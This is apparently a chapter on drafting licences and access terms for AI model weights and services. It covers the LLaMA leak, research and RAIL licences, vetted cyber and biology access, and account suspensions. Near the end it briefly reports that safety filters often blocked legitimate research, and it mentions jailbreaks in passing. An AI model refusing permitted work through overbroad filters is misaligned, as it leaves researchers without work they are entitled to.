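Meta tried case-by-case approval in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and invited applications for the weights. Meta's list of eligible applicants, quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), included academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. A week later someone posted a link to the full package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop reported that someone had asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add the link there.

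On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied it to 403 repositories because Meta's agent had stated that most of the copies infringed too. The notice couldn't stop sharing over BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

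Stricter vetting would have lowered the risk, but probably not by enough. Suppose each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With 300 recipients, it is about 95%. More careful vetting can lower the 1%, but the developer has still given up technical control of the weights.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* was not much help either. It limited use to non-commercial research and made the permission personal to the recipient, yet let the recipient distribute the software for that research with the licence attached. It imposed no duty of confidence and required no security measures. Its definition of the licensed software listed programs, algorithms and code, but not weights. A confidentiality clause would at least have given Meta a trade secret argument to add to the doubtful copyright claim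 in its notices.

In July 2023 Meta moved to open download with Llama 2 and allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence, and nobody could use the model to improve other language models (Fortune, 2023). An application procedure is still useful because it gives the developer a clear acceptance of the terms and a list of everyone it has sent a copy to.

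### Who may hold a copy

| Licence | Who may hold the weights | Permitted use | Passing copies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, research licence | Anyone who accepts the terms | Research with no commercial connection | Allowed for research, with the licence attached |
| NVIDIA, internal research licence | Anyone, companies included | Internal research and development, outside production | Forbidden, for altered versions too |
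| Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | Approved applicants from non-commercial organisations | Non-commercial | Only inside the organisation |
| Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome | Individuals and non-commercial organisations | Non-commercial and non-clinical | Allowed, with the terms attached; private recipients must be non-commercial |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Anyone | Any lawful use, with extra terms for some large businesses | Allowed, sale included |

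The AlphaFold 3 procedure comes closest to what a secret model needs. An applicant gives an organisational email address and names the university, non-profit or public body that it belongs to. Google DeepMind decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within three business days. Each file carries an identifier tied to the application, which could help trace a leak. The permission covers only copies that come directly from Google, whereas Mistral AI applies its licence to a copy from any source. Mistral's approach suits a public model, but a developer that needs to know who holds its weights should license only the copies it supplies itself, as Google does.

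Google DeepMind's paperwork for *AlphaFold 3* contains an inconsistency worth avoiding. The repository offers the code under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, but the application form still describes the code as non-commercial. In a dispute, each side will rely on the document that favours it.

The form also asks whether the applicant will share the weights with colleagues, for instance on a computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no and request a personal copy each. Monash University, in its *AlphaFold 3* guide, also leaves researchers to obtain their own weights, so that each one understands the legal limits. Personal copies make individuals answerable, but twelve copies of the 400 GB model, one for each researcher in the running example, would be harder to guard than one copy per university with named accounts.

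### What counts as research

A drafter can define research by the type of organisation, the type of activity, or both. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome terms define it by organisation and exclude companies "even if conducting non-commercial work". NVIDIA defines it by activity and lets companies use its models to develop new technologies, as long as the work is internal and stays out of production.

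Mistral AI applies both tests. The work must be personal, scientific or academic research, and it must have no direct or indirect connection with commercial activity. The definition excludes anything company staff do as part of their daily tasks and any proof of concept meant to bring in revenue. Even a university professor might struggle to show that work funded by a company grant has no indirect connection with commercial activity.

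The organisational test is easy to apply when someone asks for access, but it excludes a lot of research. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 242 papers from 2019 to 2024 whose experiments needed open weights. About half had authors at companies, and about 35% were collaborations between companies and universities. The sample favours well-cited papers, so the shares may differ among other papers. The AlphaGenome terms would make such collaborations awkward, because they forbid sharing even the model's predictions with a company except indirectly, such as through a scientific publication. Read literally, the terms would prevent a co-author at a company from seeing the raw results of their own study until it was published.

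Moonshot AI avoids the problem by not defining research. Its K3 licence instead applies a revenue test to any "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. All revenue counts, so a firm with $1 million from hosting and $25 million from consulting exceeds the limit. Internal use stays free even for that firm, as long as neither the model nor its outputs reach third parties.

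This condition is new. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the earlier K2 model only required the largest commercial users to display its name. The blog Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It adds that a signed contract with a Chinese company gives US regulators a transaction they could block, whereas they might not be able to block a plain download.

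These terms appeal to researchers because revenue and outside access are easier to prove than the purpose of an experiment. A university could run K3 for collaborators elsewhere without worrying about the threshold, as long as nobody used it commercially. A host can add other terms, though. Databricks forbids its customers to train competing models on Kimi outputs, a restriction the K3 licence doesn't contain. Because anyone may hold K3's weights, the approach only works for a model the developer is willing to publish.

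### Results and altered versions

Under these licences, a researcher can own a model's outputs and still not be free to use them in any way they like. Mistral AI claims no ownership of the text its models produce but allows only research uses of it, so a researcher can't sell a dataset made with the model. NVIDIA also disclaims ownership of outputs but forbids using its models to generate "works for sale or distribution", which on a strict reading might include a paper that prints long samples of output. That reading is probably wrong, because the same licence permits research use of outputs, but an academic licence should expressly permit publication.

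A recipient owns the altered versions it makes of an NVIDIA model, subject to NVIDIA's rights in the original, but may not distribute them and must destroy them when the licence ends. Its ownership is therefore closer to a right to stop others, perhaps including NVIDIA, from using its changes.

The definition of an altered version should make clear whether it covers distilled models. Under Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome terms, a distilled model is a derivative even if it was trained only on synthetic outputs. Mistral AI and NVIDIA refer more loosely to works "based on" the model. NVIDIA adds that an output is not a derivative, so a recipient could argue that a model trained on outputs isn't one either.

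Miller and colleagues found that combining models is another research use that requires weights. Someone who merges an NVIDIA model with a Mistral model must obey both licences, so they can't publish the result, although Mistral's terms alone would allow publication for research.

If a licence allows the recipient to share copies of the weights, Mistral's method is worth adopting. Each new recipient receives its rights directly from Mistral AI, not from whoever sent the file. If the new recipient accepts the terms, the developer has a contract with them that it can enforce directly, which an ordinary pass-through clause would not provide.

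### Hard cases

Suppose a drug company employs a scientist to study how language models represent chemistry, and she plans to publish everything. Under NVIDIA's licence, she can start at once. Mistral AI's definition excludes her because research is her daily task, and the AlphaGenome terms would exclude her because of her employer. Meta would have considered her application in 2023, though its licence never defined "non-commercial research". For secret weights, the developer should care less about whether her employer is a non-profit than about whether its product teams can access them. The developer could admit her laboratory for one named project, on separate computers, with a duty to publish and a ban on using the weights or altered versions in products.

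A university spin-out is harder because the purpose changes. A professor fine-tunes a model as ordinary research, then founds a company and wants to take the altered model there. Mistral AI would require a new licence for the altered model and any stored outputs. Under NVIDIA's terms, the answer could depend on who owns the shares, because the licensee includes every entity under the same control, and owning 50% is enough for control. A spin-out that is 60% owned by the university therefore counts as the same licensee as the university. If investors then buy new shares amounting to a quarter of the enlarged company, the university's stake falls to 45%. Unless the university controls the company in some other way, the two become separate licensees, and sending the altered model to the company would be distribution.

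Monash University advises anyone whose AlphaFold 3 project has, or may have, commercial interests to get legal advice. A licence can reduce that expense by stating in advance what a professor's spin-out company may use. It makes sense to let the company use published findings and the professor's general knowledge on the same terms as anyone else, and to require a commercial licence for the weights, altered versions of them and unpublished outputs. The professor should have to tell the developer when the company is founded, before anyone copies any files.

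In the last case, a doctoral student fine-tunes the model and wants to publish the new version so that others can check her results. NVIDIA forbids this. Mistral AI allows it for research if she states that she changed the model, but it doesn't let a company do the same, even free of charge. The AlphaGenome terms allow it if she attaches notices, and EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, for another scientific model, allows it for non-commercial purposes. When Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA in 2023 to make Alpaca, they held back the weights while they talked to Meta, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts.

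If the model is secret, the student can share less of her work. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so publishing the new version would reveal nearly all of the original and end its protection as a trade secret. She could publish her code and training data instead. She could also publish an adapter, a small file of changes that works only alongside the original weights. An adapter that switched off the model's safeguards would help anyone who later stole the weights, so the developer can fairly ask to see an adapter before she publishes it.

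### When the licence ends

None of these licences has an expiry date. Mistral AI may end its licence only if the user breaches it. NVIDIA's ends automatically on any breach, without notice, so a recipient that missed a minor term might unknowingly keep working for months without permission. Google DeepMind may withdraw AlphaGenome at any time, for a breach or for other reasons. It can also change the terms, generally on 14 days' notice, which would be hard on a team in the middle of an experiment.

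Meta's 2023 licence ended on any breach but didn't require anyone to delete the weights, and the K3 licence has no clause on ending or deletion. The other developers do require deletion, with differences that a drafter could easily miss:

- Mistral AI requires users to delete the model and altered versions but doesn't mention outputs. Its list of terms that outlast the licence omits the research-only rule, so a former user could argue that it may now sell the outputs it kept.
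- NVIDIA can demand written confirmation that the recipient has destroyed everything. However, the clause refers to "this Section 5" when it is in section 6, and section 5 is about trademarks. A court would probably see past the mistake.
- Google DeepMind requires AlphaGenome users to delete outputs and anything substantially derived from them, which by its definition includes charts and descriptions. A researcher who lost access would, on a literal reading, have to delete the figures for a finished paper.

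The AlphaGenome terms also let either side sue, as far as the law allows, until at least two years after it learned of a breach or should have. This is useful because a developer may not find out for years that someone kept a copy, and by then the ordinary time limit could have run out.

### Draft terms for the twelve researchers

For the 18-month project at two universities, the main clauses could read as follows. They assume separate clauses on security, publication and forbidden uses.

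1. **Recipients.** "The developer licenses the two universities and the twelve people named in Schedule A. A copy from any other source carries no permission."
2. **Copying.** "The universities may copy the weights provided that every copy stays on the systems listed in Schedule B."
3. **Research.** "Research means the project in Schedule C, done with the aim of publishing its results. Company funding does not by itself make the project commercial. Use in a product or service is not research."
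4. **Altered versions.** "An altered version is any model or file made by changing, compressing, merging or distilling the weights, including an adapter. The universities own their changes but must keep every altered version confidential unless the developer agrees otherwise in writing."
5. **Results.** "The universities may keep and publish findings, measurements, charts and short samples of output, including after this licence ends. Anyone may use published findings for any purpose."
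6. **Ending.** "This licence ends after 18 months, or earlier if a university fails to correct a breach within 14 days of notice. The developer may suspend use at once if it reasonably suspects a leak. Within 14 days of the end, each university must delete the weights, altered versions and backups, and an authorised officer must confirm this in writing."

The universities' computing staff should read the last clause before anyone signs the licence. If a university keeps automatic backups for 90 days, it can't truthfully confirm deletion after 14 days. The simplest fix is to exclude the model's folder from backups on the day the file arrives.

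## Writing restrictions on harmful use

The draft licence for the twelve researchers still needs a list of things they may not do with the model. Many developers have written such lists for models they published, often starting from a template called a responsible AI licence, or RAIL. A RAIL lets people use, change and share the model on terms much like those of the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but forbids certain uses, such as harassing people or spreading malware. A pass-through clause requires anyone who shares the model, or a version of it, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient.

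The *FAQ* from the RAIL Initiative, the group behind several of these licences, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to run a commercial chatbot. The company can sell the chatbot under its own contract, as long as that contract includes the original restrictions. The idea comes from "copyleft" open-source licences, which require anyone who distributes a changed program to share it on the original terms. A RAIL is looser because it requires only the restrictions to be passed on.

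### From BLOOM to Gemma

Researchers first proposed these licences in 2018, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The first open licence written specifically for a model came with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022. BigScience then produced a general version that anyone could use, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it, deleting two of the restrictions.

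These early licences also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. BigScience intended this for emergencies in which a new version would fix a dangerous fault. Users worried that they would have to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model, and a later template dropped the requirement. A drafter who needs a similar clause should limit it to faults that the developer has identified in writing.

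Meta and Google put their lists of prohibited uses in separate policies. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its earlier Gemma models, incorporate a Prohibited Use Policy published on a web page. The Chinese company MiniMax did the same in a licence from early 2025. A company can edit a web page after someone has downloaded the weights, so the parties may disagree about which version applies. A negotiated agreement should therefore attach a dated copy of the policy.

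### A smaller share of a larger total

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the almost 650,000 pages with a licence, 12.1% had one with use restrictions and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. More than a million pages had no licence, so someone who downloads a model from one of them may never see a restriction the original developer imposed.

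McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share. In January 2024 the same research group counted 41,700 models under RAILs, or 24.0% of those with a licence. The later figures imply about 78,000, so the number nearly doubled while the share halved, although the two counts may not define the category in exactly the same way.

Several large developers have moved to permissive licences, so people can now fine-tune their models without accepting a list of forbidden uses. The terms below come from the developers' own pages, from McDuff and colleagues, and from Willison.

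| Developer | Licence | List of harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its own licence for Llama | Yes, in a separate policy |
| Google | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 (April 2026) | No, though earlier Gemma models keep theirs |
| DeepSeek | Its own licence for V3 at first, then MIT for R1 (2025) | Dropped with R1 |
| Alibaba | Apache 2.0 for Qwen models (as of July 2025) | No |
| Z.ai | MIT (as of July 2025) | No |
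| Moonshot AI | Its own licence for Kimi K3 (July 2026) | No, only a duty to obey the law |

MIT, like Apache 2.0, is a permissive open-source licence. The terms that developers still add themselves increasingly concern money. Besides the Kimi K3 revenue test, Willison quotes Mistral AI's licence for its coding model Devstral 2. That licence gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

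Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains the change as a way to give developers autonomy, control and clarity, without "prescriptive terms of service". Competition probably mattered too. In April 2025 Willison wrote that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because there were good alternatives, and could be the deciding factor in choosing a different model.

Use restrictions also conflict with open-source principles. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that limit the field of use, and the RAIL Initiative agrees that its licences fail that test. The restrictions can also cause practical problems. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a set of training data, under a licence with use restrictions. It later switched to an open data licence, and McDuff and colleagues say the switch allowed it to release the models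 trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0.

Supporters reply that without restrictions, a developer may not release a model at all. A developer interviewed for McDuff and colleagues' 2024 paper described being torn between wanting to share the model and worrying about how people would use it. The developer of a secret model isn't offering open source anyway, so the only question is whether the restrictions work.

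### What people choose to forbid

The 2025 paper also covers an online tool, built by the same group, that writes a RAIL from a user's choices. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to generate 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type allowed research use only.

The tool puts ten restrictions into every licence and offers 15 more. The compulsory ones include bans on disinformation, on unaccredited medical advice and on "weaponry or warfare", so their presence in all 308 licences tells us nothing about what users wanted. The optional clauses are more informative:

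| Optional restriction | Share of the 308 licences |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving or misleading others | 25% |
| Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | 24% |
| Breaking any law | 23% |
| Creating or spreading malware | 19% |
| Building military weapons, or aiding nuclear proliferation | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or bodily harm (two versions) | 13% and 14% |

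McDuff and colleagues see a community consensus forming around these clauses, but the evidence is thin. No optional clause appeared in more than a quarter of the licences, and only about half of the users customised the list. McDuff and colleagues also suggest that people rarely chose the clauses on bodily harm because it is hard to imagine a text generator injuring anyone. That explanation may not hold for much longer, since models now control other software and, in some cases, robots.

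Developers also copy one another's wording. Most of the licences that McDuff and colleagues compared share at least a tenth of their two-word phrases with another licence. Copying saves money, and one of the developers interviewed in 2024 said that licensing was "not our expertise". But copying can also spread an unclear phrase to thousands of agreements.

### One study under three clauses

Suppose the twelve researchers, who study how the model represents facts, want to know which of its false statements people believe. They have the model write 200 answers to common health questions, half of them deliberately false, and show the answers to 300 paid volunteers. At the end of the session, they tell the volunteers which answers were false. A university ethics committee has approved the study. A defence ministry is paying for it because false health rumours have been spreading among its troops.

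The tool's compulsory medical clause forbids using a model to provide medical advice "without necessary (external) accreditation of the system". A general answer about treating a fever might count as advice even if the volunteers only judge whether it is true. It is harder to tell what "necessary" means. If no law requires accreditation for a study like this, the researchers may not need it. But the clause could also mean that accreditation is always necessary, in which case they need an exception. The first exception covers "an internal research context with independent and accountable oversight". The ethics committee provides the oversight, but a study with 300 outside volunteers may not be internal. The second exception requires supervision by a medical professional and "any related compulsory certification", and the researchers would have to work out whether any exists. Competent lawyers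 could disagree about whether the clause permits this study.

The compulsory disinformation clause covers anyone who creates "verifiably false or misleading information for economic gain or to intentionally deceive the public". The researchers create false information once the model writes a wrong answer, and they intend to deceive. But the clause probably doesn't cover them, because 300 people who agreed to take part in an experiment are not "the public" in any ordinary sense. A research grant is probably not "economic gain" either, though the clause doesn't define the phrase. Read literally, the clause could even cover a novelist who uses the model to write fiction for sale.

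Adding the most popular optional clause would change the result. It forbids using the model to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", which clearly includes the volunteers, so it would forbid the study. Another clause in the same licence would probably still allow the study, but the researchers would have to obey the stricter one, even if the developer had added it only to stop fraud.

The compulsory clause on military use reads, in full, "For weaponry or warfare." Studying health rumours has nothing to do with weapons, and protecting soldiers from rumours is far from the ordinary meaning of "warfare", though some armies treat the spread of false information as a form of it. The optional clause on surveillance is riskier because it covers "any research or development relating to military surveillance". If the ministry plans to scan soldiers' messages for the kinds of falsehood that the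 study identifies, the study may relate to surveillance. Because this clause mentions research and the one on warfare doesn't, a court might also conclude that research on warfare is allowed.

None of these clauses bans military use in general, so an army could use the model to run its payroll or translate training manuals. A developer that wants to exclude military customers or military funding has to say so directly.

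### A medical clause that a court could apply

The open-source lawyer Kate Downing has criticised responsible AI licences for vagueness. One argument for broad wording is that it covers harms nobody foresaw, and that judges already apply words like "reasonable" every day. However, judges interpret "reasonable" using centuries of past decisions, and McDuff and colleagues note that no court has tested these licences' clauses. Courts also often interpret an unclear standard term against the party that wrote it, so the developer bears much of the risk. Vague terms may also lead a careful researcher to abandon a useful study that the developer would have allowed.

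A better medical clause would describe an act that someone can observe and exceptions that someone can prove with documents. For example:

> The recipient must not use the model to answer a question about an identifiable person's symptoms, diagnosis or treatment unless:
>
> (a) the medical regulator where that person lives has authorised the system for that use;
>
> (b) a doctor licensed there approves each answer before anyone acts on it; or
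>
> (c) a research ethics committee has approved the study in writing, nobody's care depends on the answers, and participants learn of any false answer before they leave.

Under this version, the study is allowed because common health questions aren't about an identifiable person. If volunteers could ask about their own symptoms, the researchers would need exception (c). They could prove that it applied with the committee's letter, the study plan and the sheet that corrects the false answers. If they emailed the corrections a week later instead, they would be in breach. A judge could decide each of these cases without having to decide what counts as medical advice.

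This precise wording would not cover an app that recommends the same dangerous diet to everyone, because the app doesn't answer questions about a particular person. The developer could add a separate ban on unreviewed health products for the public. A research licence may not need that ban, because the draft terms already forbid use in a product or service.

Some uses will be unclear however well the developer drafts the list, so the agreement should give the universities a way to ask about them. The RAIL Initiative tells users who want an exception to contact the model's author for a separate licence. That is impractical for a model with millions of downloads, but easy for a developer dealing with two universities. The term could read: "A university may ask whether a planned use is permitted. The developer will answer within ten working days, and a use it has approved is not a breach if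 the university described it accurately." Over 18 months, the answers would also form a record of what the restrictions mean.

### Who can sue a downstream user

A restriction also needs someone who can enforce it. The pass-through clause in BigScience's general licence requires anyone who distributes the model to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement governing its use or distribution. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, points out that the clause does not specify who may enforce them. Another sentence obliges distributors to "require" their users to "comply" with the restrictions, but does not oblige them to get the users' agreement. It is also unclear whether a distributor that learns of a violation must act.

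Mitchell imagines that BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. Any agreement the harasser has is with the company. BigScience might be able to sue the company for failing to act, or the harasser directly, or neither. Mitchell might have a claim as the victim. He could not tell from the licence which of these was right.

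A lawsuit about televisions raises a similar question. The non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it ran software under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence. The licence requires companies that distribute the software to provide or offer its source code, the version that programmers can read and edit. SFC considered Vizio's response inadequate and sued in a California court in October 2021, asking for the code but no money. It sued as a buyer of the television rather than an author of the software, claiming to be a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract whom the contract was intended to benefit. According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all earlier American cases about this licence.

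SFC has won the right to a trial but hasn't yet won its case. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the court held that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim, and let the case continue. In December 2025 the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, holding that the licence doesn't oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software. SFC called the ruling irrelevant, saying it had never argued that a device must keep working after its owner modifies the software. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that in February 2026 the judge left the beneficiary question to a jury because the two sides dispute what the licence was meant to do. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reports that the jury is due to begin hearing the case on 10 August 2026.

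A verdict for SFC would not bind other courts and would help victims of AI misuse only a little. The GPL promises source code to people who receive the software, including television buyers, whereas a RAIL promises nothing specific to someone harassed by a user, who may never have touched the model. That person would have to show the licence was meant to give victims a right to sue, and Mitchell's reading suggests the wording doesn't settle this.

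A private agreement can state in one sentence who may enforce its use restrictions. Mitchell proposes that a strong licence require distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and that it let the original developer and victims enforce them too. The distributors' duties and the developer's right fit a research agreement well. Mistral AI's method of licensing each recipient directly would give the developer its own right to sue. A right for victims to sue is harder to negotiate, because a university's lawyers will resist open-ended liability to strangers. If the parties don't want to create that right, the agreement should expressly exclude it.

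Developers of public models also have a remedy outside court. The RAIL Initiative suggests asking the hosting site to remove a model if its uploader left out the restrictions. This could work for a missing licence because anyone can check the model's page. It is much less useful against someone who includes the restrictions but breaks them in private.

### Deterrence without a lawsuit

Mitchell also offers the best defence of these clauses, which is that a believable legal threat can change behaviour even if nobody sues, at least among people who read the terms and whom a court could reach. Suppose an insurer wants to use a model to guess which applicants have undisclosed illnesses. Every licence produced by McDuff and colleagues' tool forbids inferring new personal information about someone without their informed consent. The insurer's lawyers would probably find that clause and object,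 even if they thought the developer would never discover the breach.

But they could also tell the engineers to use a different model. Gemma 4's Apache licence contains no such ban, so if that model can do the job, the insurer only has to switch, though privacy or insurance law may still stop the project. Willison's remark about Llama also suggests that unwelcome terms influence companies but may only send them to other models. A criminal who can't easily be found has even less reason to care about the terms.

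Restrictions on a secret frontier model should deter more, because the recipient has no equivalent model to switch to. The twelve researchers have also signed their names, and their universities have lawyers, ethics committees and a reputation to protect. The ethics committees are the most useful of these, because they review each study before it begins. Each university should have its committee check new studies against the list of forbidden uses.

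## Writing terms for access through the developer's interface

A developer can enforce many of its terms automatically when the model stays on its servers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security workers versions of Claude with fewer safeguards, an organisation in the middle of three tiers may share its access with up to 75 people. If it adds a 76th person on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit, and Anthropic doesn't have to discover the breach or prove it in court.

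Doubts about copyright and preemption matter much less to a developer that gives access through its own interface. The researcher is in the weaker position, because the developer can end her access in the middle of a study and only the contract protects her. The clauses that limit what the developer may do therefore need the most work.

### OpenAI's terms for early testers

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) add four short paragraphs to its ordinary business terms. Researchers may use their access only for safety research and may not share it. They may not distil OpenAI's models, try to extract its technology or use outputs to train a model. OpenAI may review prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and it may withdraw any feature without notice. It may also use, without restriction,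 any feedback that researchers choose to send.

A developer testing an unfinished model has good reason to want to be able to end access quickly, and the terms are short enough for researchers to read in a minute. But two of the terms could still hinder honest research. The ban on training has no exception for small models, so a researcher who collects 5,000 answers and trains a simple program to separate the evasive ones from the frank ones would be in breach, even though that program could not compete commercially with o3-mini. A ban on training general-purpose models would be enough.

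The right to withdraw access without notice is harder to fix, because these terms don't provide for a minimum period of access, reasons for withdrawal or an appeal. A team cut off halfway through its tests might have to start again on the released version, which may behave differently.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who supply more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the access levels, and organisations that apply must accept a contract addendum. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains a similar addendum.

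| | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals and organisations | Organisations whose mission fits the research |
| Identity check | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Government ID and basic business details | Proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply |
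| Permitted work | Security work on the applicant's own systems; work for clients needs a second approval | Defensive work by the customer's own staff, on systems they own or have permission to test | The biology research described in the approved application |
| Records | Anthropic requires data retention, with exemptions for some organisations | Approval doesn't include zero data retention (an arrangement to store no prompts or answers) | Left to the main agreement |
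| Losing access | At Anthropic's "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies | At OpenAI's "sole discretion", without refund | The same |
| Objecting | Refused applicants may reapply after seven days | Users contact support about a mistaken block | No procedure in the addendum |

The two companies' suspension clauses differ in scope. Anthropic's refers to activity that violates its policies, so a researcher can at least ask which policy she violated. OpenAI's lets it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business". Read literally, this could include suspending a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

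None of these terms gives a suspended user an appeal to anyone outside the company. In an email to a programme member, Anthropic (2026) offers a form for contesting a mistaken block, but the form covers a single refused request, not a closed account. Reapplying is slow. Anthropic aims to review applications for its middle tier, Red Team Access, within two weeks, but says reviews are currently running late. Even if it met that target, correcting a mistaken refusal would take about three weeks.

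University groups may also have trouble fitting the categories. Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to show that they are an in-house red team (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses), a testing firm or a government team. Academic researchers would have to present themselves as one of these or accept the lowest tier, which doesn't cover writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). According to an earlier version of the programme page, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access.

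OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum requires customers to indemnify it, meaning they must cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise from any use of their approved accounts in breach of the addendum. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, so if a thief used a student's login to attack a hospital, the university could owe the full amount. Government bodies that can't legally give such an indemnity are exempt, which may help some state universities but not private ones. The biology addendum repeats the indemnity but leaves out the sentence that removes the limits. A university could reasonably ask for a fixed cap, and for an exception where it promptly reported the stolen login. The biology addendum already requires customers to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and to name a person to oversee access.

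Developers can also monitor users less strictly if they vet them more thoroughly. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a family of biology models. OpenAI monitors the lower tier, meant for everyday work, more strictly than the upper one, whose members need additional review. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan, but it doesn't include an API, so a study that needs thousands of automated queries would have to get access another way. Anthropic is developing a biology programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

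If a developer requires data retention and keeps the records itself, its staff could learn of a damaging result before the researchers testing the company publish it. Anthropic has designed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and by default carry out any human review themselves. A university could ask for the same arrangement. If the developer insists on holding the records, the agreement should limit who may read them and for what purposes.

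### Research that ordinary terms forbid

The vetted programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, but people who study how AI models go wrong often work under a developer's general terms, which can forbid the research. Testing how easily users can get dangerous information from a model usually involves a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safety training, which breaks a ban on getting round safeguards. Sending thousands of queries to work out a model's hidden instructions may count as reverse engineering, and training a small copy on its answers to see whether the copy inherits a fault may break a ban on competing models. A court might refuse to enforce some of these bans, but the developer can close the researcher's account anyway.

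Safeguards can also block research that no contract term forbids. In comments on the mid-2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties*, one safety researcher described cybersecurity filters as a huge problem for their team's work. Another, who does strategy research, was blocked fairly often while reviewing documents with Anthropic's Fable model. A third knew of vetted programmes for cybersecurity but couldn't recall one for the filters on AI research. These are a few people's experiences, and Anthropic has since made its filters more precise. It expects its cybersecurity filters to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often with Fable 5.1.

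### Suspended accounts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven developers and gathered the experiences of people who test their models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. In the one case they describe in detail, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

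Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. Mozilla also found few adequate appeals processes that year and recommended a fast track for researchers.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened but not how often. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. They acknowledge that they missed anyone who was too worried to start their research, and write that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. The fear of losing an account still influenced what people studied. Much of the research used Meta's Llama 2, partly because nobody could suspend a researcher who ran the downloaded weights.

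Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. A year later Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They relied on the 2024 review, so this was not a fresh survey, but they did record some changes:

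- OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper.
- Anthropic had started paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics.
- Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing" of its interface, without an explicit legal promise.

### What companies have adopted since

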